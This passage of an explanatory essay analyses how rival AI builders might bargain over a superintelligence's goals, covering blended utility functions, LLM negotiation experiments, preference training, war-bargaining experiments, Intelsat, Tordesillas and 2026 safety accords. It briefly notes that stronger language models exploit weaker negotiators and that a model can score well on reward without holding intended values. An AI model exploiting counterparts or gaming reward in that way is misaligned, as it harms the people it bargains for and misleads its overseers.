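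This objection is stronger against a blend than against a resource split. A government that owns 40 percent of future resources can change its mind about how to use them, but an AI with that government's present goals would keep pursuing those goals. Compromise also doesn't correct errors that the parties share. Britain and Spain both permitted slavery in their colonies in 1800, so no weighting of the two governments' values would have produced an AI that opposed it.

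The builders could instead have the AI pursue what each of them would want after careful reflection. That protects them against some of their own mistakes, but it requires them to agree on what counts as reflection. They could also sign for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. Moorhouse thinks this arguably made the treaty possible. But rivals who know a deal will soon expire may race to be stronger at the next negotiation.

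Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Moorhouse's summary, suggested leaving out most of the terms. If the parties can build a system wise enough to decide when a deal is void, they could sign only general principles and trust wiser people or AIs to interpret them fairly later. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that a truly wise deal would look quite different from any that Moorhouse describes. In a LessWrong comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, another reader argued that some agents would not need to sign anything, because after the race they would work out what insurance everyone would have wanted and the winners would pay. The commenter accepted early deals provided that this arrangement would replace them if it worked, and conceded that some agents might not be capable of it in time.

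Under both suggestions, the weaker side would have to rely on the winner's wisdom and goodwill. A builder that expected to lose to a generous rival would have little need for a deal. A written minimum share would protect it against an ungenerous rival, and everything above that minimum could be left to be decided later.

Even an agreement that guarantees each party a minimum share must define that share in terms that will still apply later. In the early twentieth century nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction later raised more than $600 million. A contract from 1900 that divided "all property" would not have settled who got the airwaves. Moorhouse also considers a future in which nobody owns space resources and a public body manages them. A share of resources would then have to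 become a share of political influence, which most democracies don't allow people to sell.

A blend avoids some of these problems because it scores whole outcomes instead of dividing property, but its goals can still lose their meaning. An AI told to protect a country's borders might have no sensible way to do so if most of the country's citizens lived as software on shared computers.

### People who never signed

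Most of humanity lives in neither the United States nor China. *The perpetual technological cage* warns that one or both countries may be building a permanent cage for everybody else, even if their AI does exactly what they want. A deal that is Pareto-optimal for two governments may be terrible for people whose utility functions it leaves out, and those people would have no way to renegotiate it.

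People who have no part in building superintelligence would also bear its risks. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would be exposed to the danger like everyone else, fairness requires that she receive some of the benefit.

The signatories could provide such a benefit while giving up little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 percent of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. In the square-root example, if A and B reserved a tenth of all resources for everyone else, their payoffs would fall only from 0.71 to 0.67. Going from nothing to a small share matters far more to the people outside the deal than any further increase.

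However, income doesn't give anyone a say. The signatories could add a weight for the rest of humanity, but somebody would have to decide what it wants, and governments don't always speak even for their own citizens. Waiting to ask everyone also carries a risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anybody into almost any deal. Once such systems exist, consent will be much weaker evidence that a deal is legitimate, so an early deal that included more people might be more legitimate than a later one that everybody appeared to accept.

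### Superintelligence as a prize

In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the whole discussion. They argue that nobody can currently give an AI any particular goal, so it doesn't matter whose goals would be best. They call the question a trap because it makes superintelligence look like a prize, when in their view it is "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". A leader who believes that the first builder gets to choose the future has a reason to race, even if the belief is false.

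A fair deal could do harm in the same way. Suppose A and B each value a world without superintelligence at 0.60 and think that building it carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. With square-root utility and even odds of winning, a winner-takes-all race is worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 to each, so both would rather sign a ban. Agreeing to split the resources equally removes their fear of losing to each other, which was one of their reasons to stop. Building is then worth 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64 to each, so both prefer to build. If the true risk is 50 percent, building is actually worth only 0.35, and both would have been better off with the ban.

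Supporters of a deal can reply that leaders already see a prize, as Trump's remark shows, and that avoiding the subject won't change their minds. Sharing would at least make the prize smaller. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that, before any AI firm has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, firms promise to donate a significant part of any they earn. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), signing early costs firms little because the windfall is unlikely, and firms that sign then compete for a smaller part of the market.

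Which side is right depends largely on what would happen without the deal. If the alternative is a race, sharing is better in the example, at 0.64 compared with 0.45. If the alternative is a ban that both would otherwise sign, sharing could make things worse. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a ban, under which a group of countries led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and curb dangerous research. Countries could join even if they disagreed completely about what a superintelligence should want.

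If people ever learned to aim a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares would recommend aiming it at the coherent extrapolated volition of all living humans, though they consider the proposal a distraction for now. Their main reason is that it is an obvious default that many people who disagree could settle on. It would also leave nobody with a reason to race, just like a blend with fixed weights that everyone trusts the builder to load.

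MichaelDickens, another commenter on Moorhouse's summary, argues that governments willing to cooperate should first agree not to build superintelligence, and decide what it should do only after there is a broad consensus that people know how to make it safely. On the insurance argument, that delay looks harmful, because the odds of winning usually become clearer with time. But a ban that stopped both projects would also stop most of the news about who was winning, so the two governments might still be uncertain enough to insure each other when the ban ended.

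## What experiments show about bargaining and blended preferences

Researchers can test parts of a deal on a small scale, though they can't stage a race between superpowers. They have had language models negotiate with each other, trained single models on conflicting preferences, and paid students to play bargaining games in which one player was about to grow stronger.

### Language models at the bargaining table

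If builders left the details of a blend to their AIs, the result would depend a lot on how well each AI negotiated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The models divided items, bargained over treaties, or decided together which shared projects to fund. The researchers varied the models' capability, the number of players (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted. Their main measure of capability was a model's rating on LMArena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

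More capable models increased the joint gains, but they also extracted more from weaker opponents. Suppose, for illustration, that two equal models find a deal worth 80 of a possible 100 points and get 40 each. If a stronger model replaces one of them, finds a deal worth 95 and keeps 60, the total rises but the weaker side gets 35 instead of 40. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. They also find that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models.

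A Princeton thesis from April 2026 with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, measured exploitation relative to the Nash solution in the games about items and treaties. The Nash solution already favours a side with a better disagreement point, so a leading builder that also had the best negotiator could benefit from its lead twice, through its odds in the race and its skill in the talks. Both builders could use copies of one model to remove the difference in skill, but the weaker builder would have to trust whoever trained that model.

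Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when models differed in capability, which would be good news for rival builders. In the thesis, however, signs of exploitation were strongest in dividing items and in diplomatic accords, so the result about treaties is less secure than the general trend. In the thesis's budgeting game, the models mainly struggled to coordinate when money was scarce. The thesis also includes some early games with more than two players, in which the stronger models' advantage could persist and sometimes grew as players formed coalitions or settled on an obvious option.

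*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when the players' interests conflicted strongly, more capable models did not always do better, and letting models reason for longer brought no reliable gain. Two builders who both want as many resources as possible would be close to that situation.

Weak negotiators can also accept deals that are worth less to them than walking away, a mistake that bargaining theory usually rules out. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranks ten models by their skill at strategic games and also tests them in a contract negotiation over four issues, with each side's values kept private. Higher-ranked models earned more in the negotiation, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worse than walking away. A builder that relied on a poor negotiator might sign a deal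 that is worse for it than continuing to race.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found the same weakness in bargaining between supply-chain partners, where the weakest group of models accepted such deals about ten times as often as the stronger groups. Overall, the models agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. But they took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark, and the delay cost 21 to 34 percent of the surplus. Rival builders could lose more than that if they kept racing while their AIs negotiated.

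The supply-chain study also points out that a company can choose how patient its agent acts, regardless of how much the company loses from delay. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient side gets better terms. Each builder would therefore want a negotiator that acts more patient than the builder is, and if both used one, the talks would probably take even longer.

The gains from a blended utility function depend on trading concessions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested how AI models do this in negotiations over several issues. The models could usually say what the other side wanted, but they did not reliably use that knowledge from one turn to the next. Opening offers and small accommodations shaped the result more than any plan for trading concessions. Requiring the models to spell out their proposed trades in a template made their offers clearer but no more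 effective.

Other studies complicate the link between capability and bargaining. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compared models in five games and found that larger models were not reliably better. Llama models were among the best at Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce, but not at Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way first. Models from the same family sometimes differed sharply in their willingness to cooperate. *TradeWar* (2026) cites several studies that found unstable behaviour and inconsistent gains from larger models. These findings need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who measured capability by users' ratings rather than size, but they make that trend a poor guide to how any particular model would negotiate.

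The difficulty of bargaining also depends on the parties' goals. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) tests negotiating algorithms on artificial games and on cases from real climate talks. The parties take turns making binding commitments and receive their rewards only at the end. No algorithm did best in every case, and the games became harder when the parties' interests partly conflicted or when their goals were all-or-nothing. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which each needed 60 percent of the universe, had all-or-nothing goals.

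The first version of *PieArena* (2026), which uses negotiation exercises from business schools, reported that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students. But models in such exercises pursue whatever goals their prompt gives them, give up nothing real, and can't inspect each other's code or merge. The results suggest how today's AIs might divide the gains from a deal, but they provide very little evidence about whether a winner would keep to it. They also can't show whether systems far more capable than people would extract even more from weaker partners or find ways to cooperate that current models can't use.

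### Training one model on conflicting preferences

Developers give today's large models written principles and preference data (records of which of two answers someone preferred) rather than an explicit utility function. Two builders could negotiate a set of principles, but an instruction to respect both sides' values wouldn't include a numerical weight for each side.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model that gives answers numerical scores based on the combined preferences of many annotators, then train the language model to score highly. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this method assumes the annotators' average preferences represent the varied people who will use the model, and that it risks sidelining groups with few annotators.

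Suppose that, on a disputed question, 70 percent of annotators prefer answer X and 30 percent prefer answer Y. The usual method scores X higher than Y by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A model that only maximised its score would always answer X, just as a 60-40 blend with linear utilities produced only paperclips.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. If it began by giving each answer half the time, a penalty strength of 1 would leave it answering X 70 percent of the time. With a strength of 0.1, the odds of X over Y would be 7/3 raised to the tenth power, so it would answer X about 4,800 times for every Y. How often the model gave the minority's answer would therefore depend heavily on the penalty's strength, a technical setting the two groups might never have discussed.

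A developer can instead fit a separate reward function for each group, multiply each by a weight and train the model on the sum. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* calls this linear scalarization, and it has the same form as a compromise utility function. This method can find compromises that pooled votes miss. Suppose 70 percent of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, the other 30 percent value X at 0 and Y at 1, and both groups value a third answer, Z, at 0.8. In a vote between X and Z, X would win with 70 percent. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, X scores 0.7 and Z scores 0.8, so the model learns to answer Z.

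The weighted sum works here because it accounts for how strongly each group feels, which a vote between two answers doesn't record. But the groups then need a common scale for their scores, as rival builders would.

Another method is to train a separate model on each goal and then take a weighted average of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make it 0.3 in the merged model. Developers can then change the weights without retraining. But a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters, so the merged model may not maximise the weighted sum of the two goals. The models also normally have to start as copies of the same model, so rivals who had built theirs separately could not easily use this method.

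*Beyond Compromise* (2026) tested whether chosen weights have the intended effect. It trained models on conversations from Anthropic in which people had compared answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. As the researchers moved the weights from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, the score for each quality rose or fell with its weight. They also added humour as a third goal in the blend.

This result is encouraging, but a treaty would need more than a shift in the right direction, because a builder with a weight of 0.4 would want to know how much it would get. The test also judged the models by reward scores, and a model can score well without having the values its trainers intended. Most people also want helpfulness and harmlessness together, while two governments that each want to dominate the other would be harder to satisfy. The small grid agent built by Desai, Critch and Russell served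 two parties with incompatible goals, but it had an explicit utility function for each.

Developers can avoid some compromises in chatbots by giving each user a different blend of preferences. A single AI deciding how to use a whole galaxy could not do this unless the parties divided the galaxy first. In this respect, training a chatbot for many users is more like splitting resources than running a joint project.

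*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, criticises ordinary preference training for averaging away disputed judgements. It also opposes having a model represent every preference. It proposes a floor of objective, non-negotiable requirements, with room for different values only above it. The paper argues for this proposal but doesn't measure how much minorities lose. Rival builders would have to agree on the floor before they discussed weights, and a government might find that some of its own policies fell below it. A parliament of AI delegates, such as the one Dale and Saad proposed, could also protect minorities by requiring broad agreement before the system acted.

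### Bargaining while one side grows stronger

Blended training doesn't test whether a stronger party will keep its promise. Laboratory experiments with people do.

For *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) recruited 470 students in Nanjing. In each round, a rising player and a declining player shared two pots of 10 tokens each, one after the other. The rising player proposed how to divide each pot, and the declining player either accepted or fought. If they fought at either stage, each paid 5 tokens and one of them won all 20. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight at the first stage, but only a 30 percent chance at the second.

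Fighting immediately was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens from the first pot, and once it was stronger it would have no reason to offer anything from the second. If both players cared only about their own earnings, the declining player should always have fought immediately. In the experiment, it fought immediately 56.6 percent of the time.

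The declining players were right to be suspicious. Among the pairs that reached the second stage, the average offer from the second pot was 0.47 tokens. Rising players had announced what they would offer later, but these announcements were not binding and had no measurable effect.

Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Condition | What theory predicts | Share of rounds with an immediate fight |
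|---|---|---|
| Original game | Always fight | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift: declining player's early odds are 70% | Never fight | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Never fight | 44.3% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | Always fight | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles for all 20 rounds | Always fight | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 tokens | Never fight | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 token | Always fight | 71.8% |

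*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a commitment device as something that makes agents keep their promises by restricting what they can do or by punishing them if they break their word. In the Nanjing experiment, the computer carried out the promised second offer. Fighting continued, although it should have ended because the rising player could now promise a total of 11 tokens or more. Rising players offered less than that in 42.2 percent of cases, and declining players then fought 59.8 percent of the time. Even when the total was at least 11, declining players fought 31.8 percent of the time.

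The binding promise mainly helped the weaker side. Declining players earned an average of 11.8 tokens per round with it and 10.2 without it, while rising players earned about the same either way (3.6 and 3.7). Theory had predicted a large gain for rising players, but some offered too little and had to fight, while others gave away more than they needed to. A leading builder that expected a similar result would have little reason to accept strict enforcement.

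The computer's enforcement was also perfect, and nobody has a comparable device for a superintelligence. The experiment shows roughly what such a device might be worth to ordinary bargainers, but not how rivals could build one.

Chat reduced fighting even though nothing enforced the players' agreements. Many pairs settled on an equal division, either by giving the declining player the whole first pot or by splitting both pots. When a rising player offered half of the first pot, declining players fought 31.2 percent of the time with chat and 66.1 percent without it. Announcements about the second pot still had no measurable effect, so Abbink and colleagues doubt that chat worked by making those promises more believable.

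The cost of fighting made the largest difference. When fighting cost each player 9 tokens and the rising player offered the whole first pot, only 7.8 percent of declining players fought, and fights almost disappeared in the later rounds. The danger of a disaster in an AI race has a similar effect on the payoffs, so builders who take it seriously should find it easier to keep a deal. Abbink and colleagues note that the obvious way for states to make war more costly is to build up their militaries massively, which few people would recommend as a way to keep the peace.

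The students earned about $10 each, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The players also knew the exact odds and decided alone, whereas leaders have to guess the odds and answer to parties, armies or shareholders. The direction of these effects may carry over to states, but the percentages are almost useless for estimating how often governments would fight.

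### A long future with a stronger rival

Playing repeatedly with the same partner reduced fighting in Nanjing, but it can also increase fighting. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, ran an experiment with 72 students in which one player's chance of winning a fight rose permanently from 30 to 70 percent after the first period. A fight cost each player a fifth of one period's resources, and the winner kept everything for as long as the game continued.

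After each period, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70 percent chance for the rest. Theory predicts no early fights in the shorter game. In the longer one, the declining player should fight at once, because it would probably face a stronger opponent for several periods. Once the students had some experience, they rejected 51 percent of first offers in the shorter game and 63 percent in the longer one, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). When the offer was at least half the resources, they rejected 45 percent and 61 percent, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the games.

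In the Nanjing experiment, players returned to their original strengths at the start of each round, so a declining player could punish a greedy partner in the next one. In Tingley's experiment, the declining player never regained its advantage. A builder whose rival reached superintelligence first would probably be in the same position as Tingley's declining player. If so, a longer future would make the deal harder to keep, and the parties to a compromise utility function are bargaining over a very long future.

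Fearon also blamed wars on secrets about strength, which inspections might reduce. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested secrets and commitment problems separately. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but when power was shifting, secrets made no significant difference. Quek's case study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War supported the experimental results. Learning how far ahead a rival is may therefore do little to prevent a fight if nothing stops the rival from using its lead, though one set of experiments that found no clear effect doesn't prove that secrets are harmless.

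Earlier experiments that Abbink and colleagues cite suggest that some agreements need enforcement more than others. Payments to avoid a fight reduced conflict only when they were binding, but a coin toss could reduce conflict even though either player could reject the result and fight. The loser of a lottery may thus be more willing to accept the result than Powell feared, at least when the prize is small and the winner isn't about to become much stronger.

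## What rivals have agreed in practice

Governments and armies have had to live with their bargains for decades, unlike players in laboratory experiments, who bargain for small sums and then leave. Some of these governments and armies left good records of how they set each side's share and what happened when one side grew stronger.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Instead, in 1964 it signed interim agreements with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to form Intelsat, an organisation that would own a shared network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar structure for a joint AI project.

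Members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment. Each had votes in proportion to its expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1 percent of the votes because it made the most international calls and the founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. The choice of what to measure largely decided the shares, as it does when negotiators put utilities on a common scale.

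With that share, the United States could have made every decision alone under simple majority rule. An AI that used the same numbers as weights on linear utilities would also have served only American goals. The founders gave the smaller shares some influence by requiring the American votes plus another 12.5 percent for 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia held only 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

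For decisions about budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with its three non-European allies, so the Europeans could delay a launch by only two months. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The terms reflected what each side could do without a deal. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. Comsat, the company Congress had created to run the American side, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. But the United States also had reasons to share. It needed other countries to accept ground stations on their soil, and it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, which would have been harder if it had imposed the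 network on them.

All the parties expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 on condition that members would negotiate a permanent agreement later. The United States agreed because it cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. Comsat gave up managing the network by 1979.

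The other members could not have forced the United States to give up its majority. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, needed the consent of two thirds of the members, who together had to hold two thirds of the investment quotas. The interim rules guaranteed the United States more than half of the quotas, so it could have refused. Fearon's theory gives reason to expect a strong party to refuse, but the United States had already used its majority to get the network it wanted, and it still needed its allies' goodwill.

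The original shares had become inaccurate even without a change in power. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), from the first round of talks, records that members' actual use had drifted from the forecasts used to set their quotas. A member that had invested for 10 percent of the traffic might be sending 20 percent. Members had been settling the difference through usage charges, and the committee considered adjusting investment shares at regular intervals instead.

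Intelsat lasted in this form until 2001, when its members privatised it. By then the Cold War had ended, and Intelsat faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. The organisation had outlasted its original American majority, which ended after only nine years.

Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for rival AI builders for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union never joined, and set up its own smaller network in 1971. Intelsat shows a leader sharing with its allies, partly to beat a rival, whereas the United States and China would be trying to share with each other. Second, power shifted toward Intelsat's weaker members, as they had expected, so a promise to renegotiate protected them. In an AI race the leader may pull further ahead, and the same promise would then expose the weaker side to worse terms. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing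 to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

Renegotiation was also technically easy, because the satellites carried whatever calls members sent and did not need modifying when votes were redistributed. By contrast, an AI whose goal was a 60-40 blend of two parties' preferences would keep pursuing that blend after they had agreed on 40-60, unless they had kept the power to change its goal.

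### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on this history to propose a plan called "Intelsat for AGI". A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The plan aims to give one project a monopoly on developing AGI while keeping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have a real say in relatively few decisions.

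The main attraction of an arrangement like Intelsat is that the leader might agree to it. Intelsat was also quick to set up. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the partners signed an interim agreement two years later. They could move this fast partly because they left the hardest questions for the permanent agreement. Builders who expected AGI within a few years would have little time for anything slower.

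America's allies would have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. The United States currently relies on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make advanced chips and on a Dutch one, ASML, for the machines that make them. But AGI would matter far more to armies than satellites did, so governments would be more reluctant to share the technology. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce members' promises once one of them had a decisive advantage.

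Under this plan, members share control of a project and avoid fixing major decisions where possible, whereas a compromise utility function would fix the most important one, the AI's final goal. Members could still combine the two by governing the project under interim rules and choosing the goal later, as Intelsat's members did with their permanent treaty. The weaker members would then have to trust that they would still have some influence when the goal was chosen.

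### A line across an unknown ocean

When Castile and Portugal divided the Atlantic, they knew much less about what they were dividing than Intelsat's founders, who could at least estimate the traffic. After Columbus returned from his first voyage in 1493, Pope Alexander VI supported Castile's claims with a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde. John II of Portugal objected. In June 1494, at Tordesillas, the two crowns agreed on a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands, with new lands to the east going to Portugal and those to the west going to Castile. If one crown's ships found land on the other's side, it had to hand the land over.

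This is close to the situation in which Moorhouse recommends signing, since neither crown knew what most of its half contained. Even so, they worried about news that had not yet arrived, because Columbus was away on his second voyage and might already have found land east of the new line. The negotiators therefore let Castile keep anything its ships had found by 20 June in the westernmost 120 of the 370 leagues. Some historians suspect that Portugal already knew about Brazil and moved the line to get it, in which case Portugal was insuring itself against a risk it knew it did not face. No firm evidence has settled the matter.

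The crowns also tried to make their promise hard to break by swearing not to ask the pope to release them from it, which would have been the most obvious legal way out.

The treaty helped prevent a war over the Americas, and Brazil, which a Portuguese fleet reached in 1500, lay partly on Portugal's side. But the treaty didn't fix the length of a league or name the island from which to measure, and sailors had no accurate way to find their longitude. The two crowns planned a joint voyage to mark the line, but it never took place.

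The treaty also drew the line only through the Atlantic. That didn't matter until 1521, when ships from Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, the source of the world's cloves, by sailing west. Spain and Portugal each claimed the islands as part of its half of the world. A conference of experts failed to settle the question in 1524, and five years later Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats. Modern measurements put the islands on Portugal's side, so the original division would probably have given them to Portugal without payment.

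After that, both sides gradually stopped keeping to the division. Spain colonised the Philippines from 1565, although they also lay in Portugal's half. Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line in South America, partly during the 60 years when one king ruled both countries. In 1750 the two governments abandoned the line and largely accepted the territory each already held. As in Powell's account of gradual shifts, no single settlement changed the balance enough to justify a war, but over 250 years the settlers made the original shares almost irrelevant.

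Neither crown consulted the people living in the lands they were dividing. For those people, the treaty settled only which foreign power would claim to rule them. France, England and the Dutch were also left out and rejected the treaty. They took territory on both sides of the dividing line, much as a third AI project could ignore a deal between the leading two.

The Treaty of Tordesillas split resources between Spain and Portugal, and it eroded because each crown's captains and settlers continued to serve their own side. An AI that truly had a blended goal would not favor either side. But a compromise built into an AI could be harder to undo than the treaty line, which diplomats were able to abandon in 1750.

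### Power-sharing after civil wars

Civil war settlements give political scientists more cases than two famous treaties for studying how often such bargains last. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four kinds of power the former enemies had agreed to share or divide: political office, territory, armed forces and economic resources. They then compared how long peace lasted after each settlement.

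Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of the four. One explanation is the commitment problem. A group with its own region, or its own officers in the army, can resist if the government breaks its promise of fair treatment, so it depends less on the government's goodwill.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of power-sharing, because enemies who are ready for peace may also be more willing to share power. Suppose that half of 100 settlements are between enemies who are ready for peace, and that 80 percent of those settlements last, compared with 40 percent of the others, whatever their terms. If 40 of the 50 settlements between enemies ready for peace include extensive power-sharing, but only 10 of the other 50 do, then 72 percent of the settlements with extensive power-sharing will last, compared with 48 percent of the rest, even though the terms had no effect.

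The bias could also make power-sharing look less useful than it is, because enemies who deeply distrust each other may insist on the most guarantees. Hartzell and Hoddie's sample also excludes wars that ended in victory for one side, so it can't show whether an offer to share power would have stopped those wars.

*From Words to Deeds* (Jarstad and Nilsson, 2008) examines what parties to peace accords did after signing. Peace tended to last longer where they had carried out the military and territorial terms, but carrying out the political terms had no clear effect. Jarstad and Nilsson argue that merging armies or giving up territory is a large sacrifice, so a party that does it shows that it means to keep the peace. Offering an opponent a cabinet seat is a smaller sacrifice and easier to reverse.

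For AI builders, a seat on a joint committee is probably equivalent to the cabinet post, but control over chips and data centres is closer to having an army. The civil war studies therefore give some support to a deal that leaves each builder with real power of its own, at least while keeping the promise still depends on people.

After a civil war, each side often keeps some ability to return to fighting, which helps hold the other to their agreement for years. Once a superintelligence controlled most resources, the losing builder might have no similar way to enforce a compromise.

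### What AI builders and governments agreed in 2026

As of early December 2026, the known public agreements between AI companies or governments cover safety controls, outside checks and warnings about accidents. None gives a rival's values a weight in an AI's goal or reserves a share of future resources for whoever loses the race.

An older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, comes a little closer to a negotiated compromise. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. This would remove one competitor from a race. But the charter doesn't define "value-aligned", so OpenAI would presumably judge that for itself. Nor does the charter promise OpenAI any say over the goal of the AI it helps build.

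The broadest agreement of 2026 was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to use an outside auditor and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

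Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

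The Accord makes each company responsible for monitoring itself, but if a company promised to load a rival's values into its AI, the rival or someone it trusted would need to do the monitoring. Competition law could be another obstacle. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A pact among competitors to divide up the future could face similar challenges.

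Two of the signatories had already gone further on outside checks. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

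OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though the first phase could still lead to something stronger. The episode is a small example of the problem with mutual promises, because one builder moved first and its rival said it would match it, but they had no contract that defined a match.

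These evaluators could still matter for a future deal, because someone would have to verify what the winning builder had done. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo, itself an evaluator, also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or developers ignore their findings. A builder could in principle also claim that it had trained its model on an agreed blend. Evaluators with full access could check how it had trained the model, but not what goal the model had learned.

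The main development between governments came in September, when the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

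Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

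The race continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the race models, a warning channel might reduce the damage from some accidents, but it would leave enmity unchanged because the winner would still take the same prize.

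If leaders in both countries kept command of their AI systems, they could renegotiate a bad compromise, but the winner could also break the agreement even if it was good.
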